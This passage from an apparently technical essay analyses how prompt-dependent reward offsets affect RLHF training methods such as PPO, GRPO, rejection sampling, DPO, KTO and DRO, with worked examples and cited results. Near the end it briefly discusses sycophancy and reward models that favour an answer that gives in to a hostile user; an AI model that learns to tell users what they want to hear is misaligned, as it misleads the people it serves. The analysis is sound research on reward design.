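and the error acts as a new prompt offset. An untrained critic that returns 0 for everything leaves the old offset fully in place. A critic that has moved halfway to the right answer leaves −2 on A and +2 on B, which reduces the variance of the offsets to a quarter. Reward models trained on comparisons should make the critic's task harder, because part of what it has to predict is the arbitrary constant C(x). A group of responses measures that constant directly. A critic has to infer it from other prompts, and nothing guarantees that it follows a pattern.

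As long as the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors add noise and leave the expected update alone. PPO usually relies on it for more than that. To reduce noise further, it replaces some of the final reward with the critic's own prediction a few tokens later, which is known as bootstrapping. In the most extreme form, and with no reward until the end, the advantage of a token is

V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

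The critic's error cancels if it is the same before and after the token, but the policy gets credit or blame for any error that depends on which token it chose.

Suppose the critic predicts −2 at the start of a response to A, where the correct value is −4. If the policy opens by mentioning the user's insult, the hostility becomes easier to detect and the prediction drops to −4. After a neutral opening, it stays at −2. Even if both openings lead to the same average reward, the one that mentions the insult gets an advantage of −2 and the neutral one gets 0, so training discourages the policy from acknowledging the insult. The offset now biases the advantages, and more samples won't remove that bias. If the full reward replaced the later prediction, both openings would have an average advantage of −4 − (−2) = −2, and training would favor neither on average.

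PPO's parameter λ sets how much it bootstraps, with λ = 1 meaning not at all. Wei and colleagues varied the amount of bootstrapping and the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Heavy bootstrapping lost its advantage as batches grew, as expected, because large batches average out noise but not bias. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16 responses. From 1,024 responses upwards, GRPO beat the PPO variant that bootstrapped most and tied with the others. On long terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and at 2,048 all methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

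The critic saved compute when there were few responses per batch. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. The language-model rewards came from answer checkers and hidden tests, so the offset in these runs was only the difficulty of each task, with no arbitrary constant. The critics also had access to reference answers or the tests. A critic that must predict a reward model's scores from the prompt alone may well do worse.

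### Stored reference responses

An earlier repair left PPO's critic in place and removed an estimate of the offset before the critic had to deal with it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled k responses to every training prompt from the fine-tuned model that RLHF starts from. They scored these responses once, stored the results and trained on

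r(x,y) − (1/k) · Σ_j r(x, y_j^base)

The stored responses are sampled before training, so they cannot depend on the response that the policy writes later. After the initial sampling, the baseline takes almost no compute, but it becomes outdated as training proceeds. On the hostile film-review openings of Chaudhary and colleagues, a baseline stored at the start would have been about 1.4 points too low after ordinary RLHF.

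In human-assisted evaluation of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO with a per-prompt baseline subtracted from the reward beat plain PPO in 32% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost in 15%, with the rest tied. On a second safety dataset, it won 37% and lost 31%. It isn't obvious why this would help, because subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. Shen and colleagues prove a theorem about rewards of 0 and 1, which they interpret as showing that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But the theorem describes the average size of the difference between the reward and the baseline, and subtracting a constant cannot change how much a prompt counts in the expected gradient.

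Errors in the critic are a likelier explanation. Another is that this version of PPO divides rewards by their running standard deviation. In the example, the four raw rewards have a standard deviation of √17, or about 4.1, so dividing by it shrinks the gap between a good and a bad answer from 2 to about 0.5. Without the offsets, the standard deviation is 1 and the gap stays at 2. If the weight of the KL penalty stays fixed, removing the offsets therefore makes the reward about four times as strong relative to the penalty.

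The running example makes the baselines easy to compare:

| What training subtracts | On A | On B | Good, bad on A | Good, bad on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 0 | 0 | −3, −5 | +5, +3 |
| The policy's mean for the prompt | −4 | +4 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Greedy response, if it is good | −3 | +5 | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Stored responses, a quarter of them good | −4.5 | +3.5 | +1.5, −0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 |
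| Value function halfway to the mean | −2 | +2 | −1, −3 | +3, +1 |

The scores of the greedy and stored responses differ from the mean by the same amount on both prompts, because the reward model scored them in the same context as the sample. Only the batch mean and the half-trained value function leave a difference between prompts A and B. In every row, the good answer stays two points above the bad one, so no baseline of this kind can help when the prompt changes which response scores best.

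### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO in its original form takes a further step and divides each centred reward by the standard deviation of the group:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_group

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The division changes how much each prompt counts but doesn't affect the offset, which the subtraction has already removed.

Prompts A and B both have a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by it makes no difference to them. On a third prompt, C, the good answer scores 2.05 and the bad one 1.95. Centring gives +0.05 and −0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 turns these into +1 and −1, so a gap of 0.1 pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 2.

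Dividing by the group's standard deviation may be a mistake if the reward model is noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as f_i + ε_i, where f_i is the response's true value and ε_i is noise with variance τ². The variance within a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ², and dividing by its square root gives every prompt the same total variance, whether it comes from true differences or from noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. True differences make up 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%, of the variance on A, but only 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.09), or 3%, on C. Before the division, the noise is equally large on both prompts. Afterwards it is more than three times as large on C as on A, so the most noise comes from the prompt whose responses differ least in true value.

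*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards preserves only the sign of r₁ − r₂, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. Larger groups keep more information, but the division can still change what the policy learns. In a task with a bonus for diverse answers, it moved the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19. With groups of four and eight, trained 9-billion-parameter policies landed within 0.01 of the calculated mix.

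Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *REINFORCE++* that the numerator and denominator of the GRPO formula both depend on the scored response, which introduces a bias that the factor (G−1)/G does not cover. In a group of eight, no reward can lie more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations from the mean, so the division enlarges trivial differences only to the size of ordinary ones. Their warning that the advantage explodes when a group's rewards are nearly equal therefore overstates the danger. The limit is much higher for a large batch. If training standardises over a whole batch of 1,024 responses and all but one are correct, the single failure gets an advantage of about −32.

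### Group or batch?

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise rewards within each group or across the whole batch. The mean and the divisor can be computed over different sets of rewards, and only the mean matters for the offset.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) normalised rewards using the mean and standard deviation of either the group or the batch. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 maths problems, with 128 problems per batch and eight responses to each. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Group normalisation was more stable and reached higher final accuracy than batch normalisation or no normalisation. Batch normalisation often collapsed when a few unusual samples dominated an unbalanced batch. An offset would have roughly this effect. With these rewards, the offset is the success rate on each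 problem, which subtracting the batch mean does not remove.

When the researchers changed the rewards to −1 and +1, performance with batch normalisation recovered. This is hard to explain, because the change doubles both each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalised rewards stay the same. Something else in the set-up, or chance, must account for the difference, and a later version of the paper omits the comparison. Hu and colleagues also recommend symmetric rewards for their batch-normalised method, but their reward includes the KL penalty, so doubling the gap between right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight.

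Other experiments subtract the group mean throughout and vary only the divisor. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, compares dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing. The rewards came from fixed rules, mostly about whether the answer was correct, and the choice of divisor had no significant effect on accuracy or on the growth of response length. Liu and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. However, this division destabilised training on easy problems, where nearly all rewards soon became equal, and made little difference on hard ones.

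Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, make the best case for the group's own standard deviation. Their argument concerns rewards of 0 and 1, whose variance on a prompt with success rate p is p(1−p). They prove that, for a simple kind of policy, the curvature of the objective on a prompt is at most proportional to this variance. Where the variance is low the objective is nearly flat, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation provides one. Their comparisons and those of Li and colleagues gave these results:

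| Experiment | Reward | Group deviation | Batch deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, 1.5B model, harder school maths, accuracy | 0 or 1 | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Ge and colleagues, 7B model, problems mostly solved, accuracy | 0 or 1 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 8B model, AlpacaEval win rate | Reward model | 48.7% | – | 52.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 8B model, creative-writing win rate | Reward model | 61.1% | – | 68.1% |

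The type of reward explains much of this disagreement. An answer checker has almost no noise, so the spread within a group reflects the difficulty of the problem. The division can't do much harm either. As Ge and colleagues note, a group of eight with mixed results has between one and seven correct answers, so the division can favour one such prompt over another by a factor of at most 1.5. Groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong contribute nothing under any divisor. Because the possible effect is so small, it is unsurprising that one experiment shows small gains and the next shows none. In the 7B experiment, the model could solve 68% of the problems before training, and the differences between divisors were within the variation from run to run.

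Wei and colleagues observe that with continuous rewards, such as a reward model's scores, the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude, and part of the spread is noise. Li and colleagues found that dropping the division by the standard deviation made no difference on maths with rewards of 0 and 1. With a Bradley-Terry reward model and 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, dropping it raised the win rates in the table by 3.8 and 7.0 points. The error ranges for the creative-writing scores overlap slightly, and when the researchers added a reward for diversity, dropping the division lowered the creative-writing score by 0.9 points and raised the AlpacaEval score by 3.5. One policy and one reward model aren't much to generalise from, but the result is what the noise model predicts.

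### The case for the batch

Hu and colleagues argue for dividing advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. With only four or eight rewards, the standard deviation is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the response being scored. With a thousand or more, it is nearly constant, so dividing by it does little more than change the step size. They cite ScaleRL, a large ablation study that found batch-level normalisation "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance" to GRPO's.

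They also argue that comparison within a group teaches the policy to beat its own other attempts at a prompt, when it should aim for a high reward overall. This objection to the group mean doesn't work, because the expected update is the same with a group mean as with a batch mean (up to the factor above). And with a reward model trained on comparisons, a score that is high relative to other prompts may reflect only the arbitrary constant.

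REINFORCE++ has two versions, which treat the offset differently. The version for complex tasks subtracts the group mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. In the example, it gives +1 and −1 on both prompts. Hu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python tools. The model averaged 24.1% across the benchmarks, against 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. GRPO also computed the KL penalty differently, so the divisor may not explain all of the difference between those two methods.

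The basic version of REINFORCE++ subtracts only the batch mean. In the example, the bad answer to B still gets +0.73 and the good answer to A gets −0.73. Hu and colleagues report one success for this version. After training on 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of them but almost none from the following year's competition, even with sixteen attempts at each. REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and, with sixteen attempts at each, 40% of the new ones. This experiment tests memorisation on a tiny dataset, and it doesn't separate the effect of the mean from that of the divisor.

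The experiment on general RLHF is more relevant to the offset, because it used a Bradley-Terry reward model and 20,000 varied prompts. Leaving the offset in place did no visible harm. REINFORCE++, which used one response per prompt and subtracted only the batch mean, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6, both with four responses per prompt, and ReMax scored 45.1.

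This may be because real offsets are smaller than those in the running example. The example's offsets make the total variance of the reward 17 times the variance within a prompt, whereas Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's estimates for released reward models imply a ratio of only 1.5 to 2.8. If a policy's own responses vary similarly, a moderately larger batch could average out the extra noise, and a developer who samples one response per prompt can cover more prompts with the same number of responses.

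## Training methods in which the offset does not cancel

Per-prompt baselines can subtract out the offset because the reward enters the update as a plain factor. Many training methods first discard low-scoring responses, turn scores into labels, take the lowest of several scores, or cut off extreme values. If the offset has already influenced one of these steps, subtracting it afterwards doesn't help.

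### Keeping the best samples

In rejection sampling, developers sample many responses, keep those with high scores and fine-tune the policy on them as if they were human demonstrations. Suppose a developer samples each of the four answers in the running example once and keeps the top half. If the developer ranks all four together, the top two are the answers to the polite prompt B, which score 5 and 3. The developer therefore keeps the bad answer to B and discards both answers to the hostile prompt A. Ranking within each prompt keeps the good answer to each.

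The first fine-tuning step on the kept responses is, up to a constant, a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for kept responses and 0 for discarded ones. Pooled ranking gives both answers to B a reward of 1 and both answers to A a reward of 0, so the expected update is zero on both prompts. Ranking within each prompt gives an expected update of 0.25 in favour of the good answer on both.

Real offsets do less damage. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of variation that lies between prompts. At the shares they found, if offsets and advantages are both normally distributed, responses kept by pooled ranking beat their own prompt's average by 60% to 81% of the margin achieved by ranking within large groups and keeping the same fraction. Pooling still weakens the training signal and shifts it towards prompts with high offsets.

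Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, popularised a method that samples K responses to each prompt, fine-tunes on the best one and repeats. They also describe global ranking, which takes one response per prompt and keeps the best 1/K of the batch. They consider global ranking more sample-efficient, but call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" for a reward model trained on comparisons within a prompt, so they mainly rank responses to the same prompt.

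RAFT and PPO were also tested with noisy rewards. In one condition, about four fifths of the prompts kept their original rewards. For the rest, random noise was added to each score, and all of a prompt's scores were shifted by the same amount, between −0.75 and 1. RAFT with 32 responses per prompt learned almost as well as without the noise, while PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. The shift itself cannot affect RAFT, because it leaves the ranking within a prompt unchanged. PPO sampled one response per prompt, so it had no direct way to separate the shift from the quality of the response.

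Several recent pipelines avoid most of the problem by using an answer checker to accept responses. Correctness means the same thing for every prompt, so one acceptance threshold can serve for all of them. The remaining offset is the prompt's difficulty, which determines how many responses pass. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that five of the 100 problems in one training set had no correct answer among the 192 sampled for each. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps the first of eight responses to pass, which yields training examples for only 32% of its 6,000 prompts.

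*WHALE* (2026) keeps every accepted response, so a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. This imbalance does not bias the update's direction as long as the samples come from the current policy, because the method is then equivalent to a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sets a separate pass mark for each task, which accounts for differences between tasks but not between prompts within a task.

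With a learned reward model, ranking answers within each prompt is safer than applying one threshold across prompts. *Helios* (2025), which presents a language model for the energy sector, ranks the answers to each question with a reward model trained on pairs and keeps the top few. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) applied one threshold to the scores of 357,300 samples and kept 57% of them. Training on the kept samples did worse on every benchmark than weighting the samples by reward. The paper does not compare either method with ranking within each prompt, so the result does not show how much of the harm came from prompt offsets.

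Ranking within a prompt can select a poor answer, because all the candidates may be poor. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) addresses this with a threshold. For each user history, the researchers sample several chains of reasoning and measure how much each one improves a model's prediction of the correct item, compared with a prediction from the history alone. They keep the best chain only if the improvement is positive. Both predictions use the same history, so whatever makes that user easy or hard to predict largely cancels, and zero still means that the reasoning made no difference.

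### When the offset is worth keeping

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide evidence for pooling raw scores. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, with four responses each, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserved the order within each prompt but lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Responses selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection.

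The offset was informative here because some prompts had better responses than others. About 26% of the variation in the human ratings came from differences between prompts, and a reward model's average score for a prompt correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Subtracting the reference average moved places from prompts whose responses were all good to prompts whose responses were all mediocre.

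Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the selection. Someone collecting good examples to imitate may want to leave out prompts that nobody answered well, but teaching the policy which of its own answers to prefer requires comparing answers to the same prompt. The researchers also trained a small model on preference data filtered in each way. The two filtered sets had little overlap, but the resulting policies were indistinguishable and neither was clearly better than the starting model, so the experiment does not settle which filter is better for training.

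Developers who want to pool scores across prompts can train the reward model for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss for a prompt's responses into an error in the differences between responses and an error in their average. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the second term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model trained without it ranked slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), so accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model selects across prompts.

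### Asking the policy for a high reward

Another family of methods treats reinforcement learning as prediction. A model learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the reward the episode eventually earned. At test time, the user specifies a high reward and the model produces the actions that usually went with high rewards. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. The language-model version, conditional supervised fine-tuning, adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each training response and supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use.

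If the markers come from raw rewards, the offset can determine them. With a cutoff at 0, both answers to B are marked good and both answers to A are marked bad. The model then learns that a good response to B is equally likely to be either answer, and it never sees a response to A marked good. Replacing the marker with the exact reward doesn't solve this, because the user would have to know the offset to request the right number. A request for a reward of 5 works on B, but no response to A has ever earned 5, and the correct request there would be −3. Marking responses by whether they beat the average reward for their prompt solves the problem for both prompts.

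This repair is enough when all the uncontrolled text comes before the response. When chance events come afterwards, a high reward can also record good luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling problem. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The data contain both actions equally often, along with a third that never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that earned 1, two thirds therefore contain the safe action and one third contain the bet. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies these proportions, and its average reward is

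(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data cannot help, because the model's prediction is correct. A third of the episodes that earned 1 contained the bet, and selecting for that outcome removed all the episodes in which the bet lost. In a conversation, the bet could be a confident guess that the user happened not to check.

Paster and colleagues prove when such a request is safe. Assume unlimited data and a model that predicts actions perfectly. The model can then reliably deliver an outcome z if and only if learning that z occurred would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses:

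p(s_t | history) = p(s_t | history, z)

Here s_t is the next state, and the history includes the actions taken so far. Winning a bet violates the condition because knowing that the bettor won changes the probability of each dice roll. The *expected* reward of the behaviour satisfies the condition.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's reward with an estimate of this expectation. It sorts episodes into clusters. One part of the training objective rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions, and another penalises clusters that help predict what the environment does next. ESPER then gives every episode its cluster's average reward and trains the policy on those averages. On the gambling problem, conditioning on raw rewards averaged −0.02, while ESPER got the maximum of 1. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 81% of games and conditioning on raw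 rewards won about 57%. Training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the raw-reward version.

ESPER relies on a reasonably good model of how the environment responds. In the game 2048, the model must predict where the next tile appears. For a chatbot, it would have to predict the user's next message, which is much harder. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only on games and the gambling problem.

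*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared conditional fine-tuning with other methods on language models of up to 30 billion parameters. DPO, described below, did at least as well at every size, and significantly better from 13 billion parameters upwards. But the training data were preferences between responses, so the comparison gives little evidence about what happens when a prompt determines the label.

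### Thumbs up and thumbs down

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Write u(x,y) for log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The DPO loss for a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ(β·u(x,y⁺) − β·u(x,y⁻))

For the optimal policy, β·u(x,y) equals r(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is the highest KL-penalised average reward achievable on the prompt. Both responses have the same V(x), so it cancels in the difference, along with any prompt offset.

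Users of a deployed chatbot usually rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two. Without a second response to the same prompt, the offset V(x) does not cancel, so methods that train on this data have to account for it.

KTO, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, replaces the second response with a reference point z. With equal weights for both kinds of feedback, its loss is

1 − σ(β(u(x,y) − z)) for a thumbs up, and 1 − σ(β(z − u(x,y))) for a thumbs down

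Ideally, z would be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing that is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages u over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the result as z for every example in the batch. Removing z lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on school maths problems and 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

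The reference point tracks how far the policy has moved, not how generous the users behind a particular prompt are, so it doesn't remove the offset their generosity creates. Suppose hostile users approve of 30% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, while polite users approve of 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 points in both groups. Suppose also that the dataset contains equal numbers of good and bad answers, with β = 1 and z = 0. A policy that starts at 50% good answers then moves towards 100% on the hostile prompt but stops at 67% on the polite one. Training keeps reinforcing both kinds of answer on the polite prompt because most of the feedback is positive, even for bad answers. On the hostile prompt most of the feedback is negative, so training pushes both kinds down, but it pushes bad answers down more strongly.

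The experiments in the KTO paper could not reveal this effect because their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels came from preference pairs. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but the preferred response in each pair was labeled thumbs up and the other thumbs down. Even in the experiments that kept only one response per prompt, the label had come from a comparison with other responses to that prompt. Real users' ratings also depend on their standards and mood.

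Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, estimate the missing term instead. Their method, DRO, trains a policy and a separate value network V together by minimising

½ · E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β·u(x,y))²]

The optimal policy and the true V(x) provably minimise this loss, and no other pair does if the dataset covers the same responses as the reference model. Adding C(x) to the reward adds C(x) to the true V(x) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

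Unlike dropping an ordinary baseline, dropping V(x) would change the expected update, because the responses come from a fixed dataset and not from the current policy. In the running example, suppose β is 1 and good and bad answers are equally common in the dataset and under the reference model. With the correct V(x), the policy learns to give the good answer 88% of the time on both prompts. With V fixed at 0, it gives the good answer 99.7% of the time on A but only 60% on B. As with clipped ratios, the positive offset on B keeps the policy close to the dataset and the negative offset on A pushes it away.

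Richemond and colleagues derive a bound on this error. The policy's log-probabilities differ from the optimal ones by at most

(2/β) · max over y of |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where μ is the distribution of responses in the dataset, π is the policy that training with V produces, and V^π is the value that would have been right for it. The bound is zero if V is right, or if the policy ends up with the same probabilities as the dataset.

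In experiments with T5 models, DRO beat KTO in 63% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 58% at 3 billion. These results overstate the case for a learned V(x), because the labels for KTO again came from pooled selection. Each response that scored above its batch's average got a thumbs up, so every response to a prompt with a high offset could have received one, however bad. A comparison between two versions of DRO is more informative. The version with several values per batch beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the version with a single value per batch.

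Like PPO's critic, the value network has difficulty predicting a reward model's arbitrary constants. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be easier to predict, since a hostile message suggests a low rating.

### Combining several reward models

Developers sometimes score each response with several reward models, hoping that if one wrongly gives a response a high score, the others will not. Averaging the scores is safe because the average of the models' constants C(x) is just another prompt offset, but taking the minimum or median is unsafe because the constants influence which model determines the result.

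Suppose one model gives the good and bad answers to prompt B scores of 5 and 3. A second model has a much lower constant on this prompt and wrongly scores the bad answer higher, giving −6 and −5. The minimum is −6 for the good answer and −5 for the bad one. Both minimums come from the second model, so the bad answer ranks higher and the first model has no influence. Subtracting each model's average over the two answers first changes the scores to +1 and −1 for the first model and −0.5 and +0.5 for the second. The minimum is then −0.5 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one, so the good answer ranks higher.

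A median over three models fails in the same way if their constants are far apart, because the median is always the score from the model with the middle constant. Some ensembles use the mean minus the standard deviation to penalise disagreement. This equals the minimum when there are two models. With more models, differences between the constants count as disagreement even if the models rank the responses identically.

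Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during reward-model training, using the penalty described earlier, which pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. The members of an ensemble only need a common zero point. If they all train on the same pairs, they can share one even when the policy's responses later become much better than the training responses. Subtracting each model's group average during policy training is more exact and works on new prompts, but it requires several responses to each prompt.

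Anchoring makes the scores comparable but does not make the models' errors independent. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size and found that ensembles were more robust when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Ensembles still did not correct errors that all their members shared. For example, policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write summaries that were too short.

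Another option is to convert scores to ranks within each prompt, which also removes differences in scale. *RewardBench 2* (2025) does this to compare how reward models score responses from different language models.

### Transforming scores after subtracting a reference

Many training systems squash or clip rewards to limit the effect of extreme values. Dong and colleagues note that clipping and normalisation are critical to PPO's success. If the offset is still present, these steps can erase the difference between a good and a bad answer:

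| Reward used in training | Good, bad on A | Good, bad on B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −3, −5 | 5, 3 |
| Clipped to between −2 and 2 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Sigmoid of the raw score | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Sigmoid after subtracting the prompt's mean | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Sigmoid after subtracting a bad reference answer's score | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50 |
| Quantile among reference answers, half of them good | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |

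Applying the sigmoid to raw scores shrinks the gap between good and bad from 0.46 to 0.04. A baseline would still centre the results, but it would not restore the gap. Subtracting before applying the sigmoid avoids this.

Subtracting a reference answer's score has a natural interpretation. If the reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, then

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref))

is the probability that a labeller would prefer the response to the reference answer. This number means the same on every prompt if the references are of similar quality. A reference that happens to be good on A and bad on B creates a new offset, although averaging over several references reduces it.

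A quantile goes further and discards the scale of the scores too:

q(x,y) = P(r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref(·|x)

A response with q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to all the scores on that prompt, or stretching them, does not change q.

The quantile also solves DRO's problem with V(x). For any reward, V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of those responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. Using q as the reward therefore gives

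V = β · log ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · log[β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

which is about 0.54 on every prompt when β is 1. Training no longer needs a value network, but someone has to sample and score enough reference answers to estimate q.

Quantiles can treat a trivial gap between two responses like a large one, as can dividing by a group's standard deviation. They also become uninformative once the policy improves so much that nearly all its responses beat every reference answer, because those responses all get a quantile of 1. The choice of reference model also matters. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection experiment, using six responses from one language model as the reference, instead of twelve from two models, lowered the average rating of the selected responses by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

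### Safety thresholds

A safety filter that blocks every response scoring below 0 would block the good answer to A and let through the bad answer to B. Even with less extreme offsets, a raw threshold can keep a very different share of responses on new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the models, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind.

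A threshold for harm needs a zero point that means the same thing on every prompt, so the scores have to come from a model trained on labels for single responses. Calibrating scores within each prompt does not provide this zero point. If someone asks how to make a poison and every reference answer gives instructions, the least detailed recipe gets a high quantile but is still dangerous.

Labels for single responses do not guarantee that zero point, because they depend on the habits of whoever gave them. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on four levels of feedback from real conversations that uses the expected level as its score. These scores share a scale, but a response can score low because the user was already angry. A developer can check a threshold by measuring how many responses labelled bad pass it for each kind of prompt.

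## When the prompt changes which response scores best

The repairs so far correct the level of the scores on each prompt but rely on the reward model to rank the responses correctly. In the running example, the hostile user in prompt A and the polite user in prompt B ask the same question, so the same answer should be best for both. Suppose the bad answer to A now scores −2 instead of −5, perhaps because it gives in to the user. The good answer still scores −3, so the reward model ranks the bad answer above it.

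If the policy gives each answer half the time, its mean reward on A is −2.5. Subtracting this leaves −0.5 for the good answer and +0.5 for the bad one. The score function is +0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. Either sample therefore gives a gradient of −0.25, so the baseline has removed all the noise, and every sample pushes the policy towards the bad answer.

A different baseline would not help. When the policy gives the good answer with probability p, the expected gradient is

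p(1 − p) · [r(x, good) − r(x, bad)]

and any number subtracted from both rewards drops out of the bracket. The bracket is −1 on A and 2 on B, so the context interaction is −1 − 2 = −3. Larger batches only make the wrong update more reliable. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes it larger. The deviation on A is now 0.5, so the advantages become −1 and +1, and the push towards the bad answer to A is as strong as the push towards the good answer to B. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy still gives the good answer to the polite user 88% of the time, but to the hostile user only 27% of the time.

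### Interactions that the task calls for

A change in the prompt should sometimes change which response scores best. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of a medical question, where the better response may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They built a dataset in which each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay with nutritional facts is better for a student writing for a nutrition class, and the one about the pizza industry is better for a student preparing for a business competition.

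Without the context, reward models could only guess, and they picked the intended response about half the time. With a sentence stating what mattered, a reward model with 13 billion parameters was right 88% of the time. With a description of the user's situation, it was right 77% of the time, while people agreed with the intended answer in at least 95% of the cases they checked. When the context asked for deliberately bad responses to real chatbot prompts, the same model still chose the response that people had originally preferred 72% of the time. So a reward model's ranking of responses can fail to change with the context when it should, and training on examples where the context determines the better response can correct this. A smaller model fine-tuned partly on this dataset reached 96% to 98% accuracy on new prompts from it.

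*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models that adapt to a user's past choices. The test reverses the choices shown in the context, keeps the two candidate responses fixed, and counts how often the predicted preference flips. It includes only reversals that change the right answer under the dataset's own rules, because a high flip rate is good only where the ranking should flip.

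### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is by definition an interaction between prompt and response. "Yes, you're right" agrees with one user and would make no sense as a reply to another, so a reward for agreement cannot be a fixed bonus for certain responses. It is not a prompt offset either, because it changes the score gap between an answer that agrees and one that corrects.

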